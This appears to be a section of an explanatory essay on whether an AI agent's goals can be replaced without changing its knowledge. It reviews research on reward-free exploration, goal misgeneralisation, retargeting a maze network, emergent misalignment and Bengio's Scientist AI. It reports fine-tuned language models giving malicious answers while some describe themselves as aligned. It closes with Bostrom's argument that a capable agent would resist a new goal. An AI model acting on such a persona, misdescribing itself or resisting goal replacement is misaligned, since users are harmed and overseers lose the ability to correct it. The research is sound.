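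### The price of being ready for any goal

A real agent can try to avoid this problem by exploring before it has a goal. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that learns its reward only after it can no longer explore. They asked how many episodes it must explore to be able to find, for any reward, a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible.

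Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Without constants, logarithms and smaller terms, the results are:

| When the agent learns its reward | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Before exploring | SAH²/ε² |
| After exploring, the minimum for any algorithm | S²AH²/ε² |
| After exploring, enough for the algorithm of Jin and colleagues | S²AH⁵/ε² |

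Not knowing the reward unavoidably multiplies the exploration needed by a factor of about S, the number of states. In a building with 100 states, a robot that doesn't yet know its goal needs about 100 times as much exploration as one that does. With 4 actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.2, the formulas give 4 million episodes for a known reward and at least 400 million for an unknown one. The formulas leave out constants, so the ratio is more informative than the totals.

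A lift with unreliable buttons shows where the extra factor comes from. Suppose each of four buttons takes the robot to one of 100 floors at random, with different probabilities for each button. If the robot collects cans and knows how many are on each floor, it needs only one number per button, the average number of cans it will find after pressing it. If someone might later reward it for reaching any combination of floors, it needs to know how often each button leads to each floor, or about 100 numbers per button. The proof by Jin and colleagues uses an environment with many such lifts, whose probabilities are so nearly equal that the agent needs a great many trips to tell them apart.

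Their algorithm explores without an outside reward by using rewards of its own. For each state and each step of an episode, it sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and learns policies for getting there. It then chooses among these policies at random to collect data, and uses the data to estimate the transition probabilities. Once the real reward is given, it plans with those estimates. It can ignore states that are almost impossible to reach, since no policy could collect much reward there. The agent therefore gets its goal-neutral knowledge by pursuing many artificial goals, which fits the theorem that an agent able to achieve enough varied goals must have accurate information about its environment.

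The 2020 paper's lower and upper bounds on the number of episodes needed differ by a factor of H³, which is 8,000 for episodes of 20 steps. Later work closed this gap for environments in which the effects of actions can change from one step to the next. Ménard and colleagues showed in 2021 that S²AH³/ε² episodes are enough, and Ridel and Cohen (2026) proved in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that this many are necessary. With a known reward, the same setting requires SAH³/ε² episodes, so an unknown reward still requires S times as many.

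It disappears, however, if the agent only has to prepare for a moderate number of goals. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, assume a list of rewards that is fixed in advance but hidden from the agent while it explores. The list can be as long as any fixed power of S, A and H, so it could contain 10,000 rewards for a building with 100 states. For small enough ε, the agent needs only about SAH³/ε² episodes to do well on all of them, as few as for a single known reward. Ridel and Cohen extended this result to lower levels of accuracy.

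A long list of rewards requires little extra data because the risk of misleading data falls exponentially as data accumulates. If the data has a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading about any one reward, it has at most a 1% chance of being misleading about at least one of 10,000. To keep the overall risk fixed, the amount of data has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of rewards. That logarithm becomes as large as S only if the number of rewards is exponential in S. A robot can therefore prepare for thousands of possible goals with almost as little data as for one, as long as it explores for more than one goal.

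These theorems assume that the environment is small enough to list in a table, that the agent always knows which state it is in, and that it keeps everything it has learned.

### Skills that survive while the goal goes wrong

Training can also produce an agent whose skills carry over to new situations while its goal doesn't. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

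In another of their experiments, an agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which required a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent often collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the surplus keys earned it nothing. A third agent had learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

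The CoinRun agents' skill at running and jumping evidently didn't depend on pursuing the coin, but nobody had replaced their goal. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward couldn't determine which goal the agents would learn. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents were much more likely to pursue it in the test.

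The failure may also have been partly due to missing knowledge. An agent that can find the end of the level by looking for the wall doesn't need to recognise a coin. If it never learned to, the designers couldn't give it the intended goal by changing its motivation alone. Langosco and colleagues say that skills roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward. But in their own agents, the part that chose actions and the part that estimated returns had learned different substitutes for the coin, so no single component contained the goal.

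Better knowledge can make a wrong goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent with one model of what its actions do and another of how good the results are. If the second model is wrong, improving the first will make the agent better at pursuing the wrong thing.

Changing the training objective may help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training that maximizes average reward with training that reduces regret in the levels where it is largest. Regret is the difference between what an agent earned and what it could have earned. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one level out of 1,000. An agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.1% of its average reward, but it fails completely in that one level, so training on the largest regret would strongly penalize it. In grid worlds, agents trained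 this way were more likely to pursue the intended goal, although the method did not always find the best policy.

### Redirecting a network in a maze

Langosco's team also trained mouse-like agents to find cheese in mazes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one agent's neural network to see whether they could change its destination without further training. In training, the cheese had always been in the five-by-five region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes towards the top right corner. The researchers could predict which it would do from three distances in the maze with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

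A layer about halfway through the network had 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly matched the layout of the maze. Eleven of these channels had high values at the position of the cheese. Unlike the CoinRun agents, which may never have needed to detect the coin, this network had learned to locate the cheese even in places where it never appeared during training.

The researchers then set one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to 5.5, at a place they chose in the maze. The network often went there instead of to the real cheese. The edit sometimes failed to redirect it, especially if the chosen place was far from the route to the top right corner. They measured success by the average of the probabilities that the network gave to each correct step towards a target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven.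 Moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network must also track it.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network's goals are "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". Changing one number in 32,768 can redirect the network while it continues to find its way round walls. But the edit may have changed a belief instead of a goal. If the channel represents where the cheese is, a high value in the wrong place would make a cheese-seeking network go there without altering what it seeks. The researchers also found that subtracting a certain pattern of activity made the network ignore the cheese, and that this was often equivalent to the network not seeing the cheese.

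Under either interpretation, every new destination was a place in the maze, and the network already represented places. The experiment doesn't show that anyone could redirect the network to the longest corridor or the darkest wall. Those goals might require it to detect features it had never needed.

### Changing a language model's apparent values

Language models learn about a much wider range of things before anyone trains them to behave in a particular way. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer 6,000 programming requests with code containing security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that this happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a broader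 set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training requests said the same kind of code was for a security course.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect with bad advice about health, law, car repairs and other subjects. They also produced it with reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers. The reward is a single number per answer, which carries very little information, so the researchers suggest that the training may have drawn on something the model already represented. They compared the model's internal activity before and after training and found a pattern they call a toxic persona. Adding this pattern to the original model made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Training on about 200 harmless examples also removed the misalignment that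 insecure code had caused.

Other researchers have since found similar patterns in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) adjusted individual features in four models with public weights. These adjustments could make up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, or return a misaligned model almost to normal.

A model's apparent values can therefore change a great deal after very little training. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) examined whether its knowledge changes too, using four families of models. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. None of the four showed a statistically detectable loss on 228 general-knowledge questions after training on insecure code. However, two scored about 2.3 percentage points lower,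 and a test of this size could miss a real loss of a few points.

But when the models answered a morality questionnaire in the roles of 100 different people, their answers were more extreme after fine-tuning. GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest point on the scale 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 73% after training on insecure code, and 48% after training on secure code. Its answers in the same role also became less consistent. The model evidently kept most of its facts but lost some of its ability to portray how people differ, which is also a kind of knowledge. The result for secure code suggests that a good part of this loss came from narrow training in general, not from the change in values.

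Nadaf found another limit to separating goals from knowledge. In one model with 14 billion parameters, he identified a small set of internal directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one and that existed before any harmful training. Blocking them throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size changed nothing. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training examples, so Nadaf did not separate that behaviour from the change in values.

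It is also doubtful that these models have exchanged one goal for another. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained a model separately on six kinds of harmful data. Of the resulting models that gave harmful answers, some described themselves as misaligned, but others identified themselves as aligned AI systems. A person whose goals had really changed would probably change how they described themselves as well as how they acted, unless they were lying.

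The most likely explanation is that a model trained on an enormous amount of text can already imitate many kinds of speaker, and the new training makes some of them more prominent. This changes behaviour with little effort, but it works because the model can already imitate a malicious adviser. It is much weaker evidence that developers could just as easily give a model a goal unlike any in its training data.

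### Goals depend on the terms of the world model

AIXI can keep the same goal whatever it learns, because it maximises a number that it observes. But most goals people care about concern things outside the agent. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, argues that changing the agent's model can leave such a goal undefined. His example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that doesn't refer to atoms, its goal is no longer defined.

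An agent in this situation has to translate its goal. For small models, de Blanc proposes matching the states of the old model to those of the new one so that both make similar predictions about the agent's observations and the effects of its actions. He tried this on an agent that wanted to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor and believed the corridor had four positions, then discovered it had five. His program matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. The middle position of the longer corridor corresponded about equally to the two inner positions of the shorter one.

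If the agent had instead wanted to stand second from the left, the same correspondence would have given the second position a value of 1 and the middle one a value of about 0.5. Better knowledge of the corridor would have unintentionally changed the agent's goal slightly, since it had wanted only one position and would now value another about half as much. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models.

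His argument starts with a change in knowledge, but it is also relevant when someone changes the goal. A new goal has to be defined in terms of things the agent's model represents. If the model leaves out something the goal depends on, as one robot's model left out the colour of the lamp, replacing the goal also means extending the model.

This is a strong objection to the idea that a developer can always replace an agent's goal without changing its knowledge. It is not an objection to the orthogonality thesis, since each goal could still have a world model in which it makes sense. The objection is also weaker if the old terms are still useful approximations. People who learn quantum physics can still set a thermostat, because temperature remains a good summary of what happens in a room.

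### An AI with knowledge and no goals

One proposal for safe AI tries to leave the goal out instead of replacing it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that the danger comes from giving powerful systems goals of their own. They propose a "Scientist AI" that combines a world model, which produces causal theories to explain what it observes, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. The system would not act in the world to achieve anything, but people could use it to help with research or to check the actions of more agentic systems.

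The proposal depends on separating knowledge from goals. The success of pretraining on text is good evidence that a system can learn a great deal without pursuing a reward. The theorem about general agents doesn't count against the proposal, because it doesn't imply that a system with a world model must have goals.

But a system without goals of its own still has a training objective, and this affects what it learns. It may leave out something important if knowing it would hardly reduce its error, as Vakalis found with models trained only to predict. A system that doesn't act also needs people or other machines to collect its data. If they collect it while pursuing their own aims, the data may not cover the places that a later question is about. Learning about causes is particularly difficult because it often requires somebody to intervene.

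The safety argument also has a tension, because the more completely Bengio and his colleagues separate knowledge from goals, the easier it would be for someone else to add a goal. A person could repeatedly ask the system which action is most likely to bring about a certain result, and have another program carry out the answer. The combined system would be much like one of McCarthy's planning programs. The proposal includes strategies to guard against agentic behaviour that emerges unexpectedly, which is a different problem from a user deliberately adding a goal.

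### When replacement works

Suppose the owner of the can-collecting robot now wants it to collect umbrellas. The change will be easy if the robot's earlier experience included the places where people leave them. The rats that explored a maze before they found food there also had useful experience before they had the goal. A robot that had always gone straight to the canteen would have to explore first or learn from another robot that had been elsewhere.

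The robot also needs spare capacity, because broad experience doesn't help if the robot has to discard most of it. In the example with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, a policy for one goal consists of 2,000 choices, one for each state at each step. A table of every transition probability an agent might need for an arbitrary goal has 100 × 100 × 4 × 20 = 800,000 entries. If the effects of actions don't change over time, the table shrinks to 40,000 entries, and a model that exploits regularities in the building could be much smaller. But a robot with just enough memory for the policy can't store either table.

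Finally, the robot must already have learned the features that the new goal depends on, in a form it can plan with. A robot that recognises umbrellas and has a map can treat an umbrella as a new destination, much as the maze network treated an edited position as the cheese. If it has always ignored umbrellas, it will need further training, which may damage other skills. Practice on the new task may be enough, as it usually was for the simulated robot arms that Anand and colleagues trained.

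A capable agent might also prevent the change. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it keeps that goal in the future, so it has a reason to resist a replacement. The maze network could not resist because it had no information about the researchers or their edits. An agent that knew enough to pursue almost any goal would probably also know that someone was about to give it a new goal.
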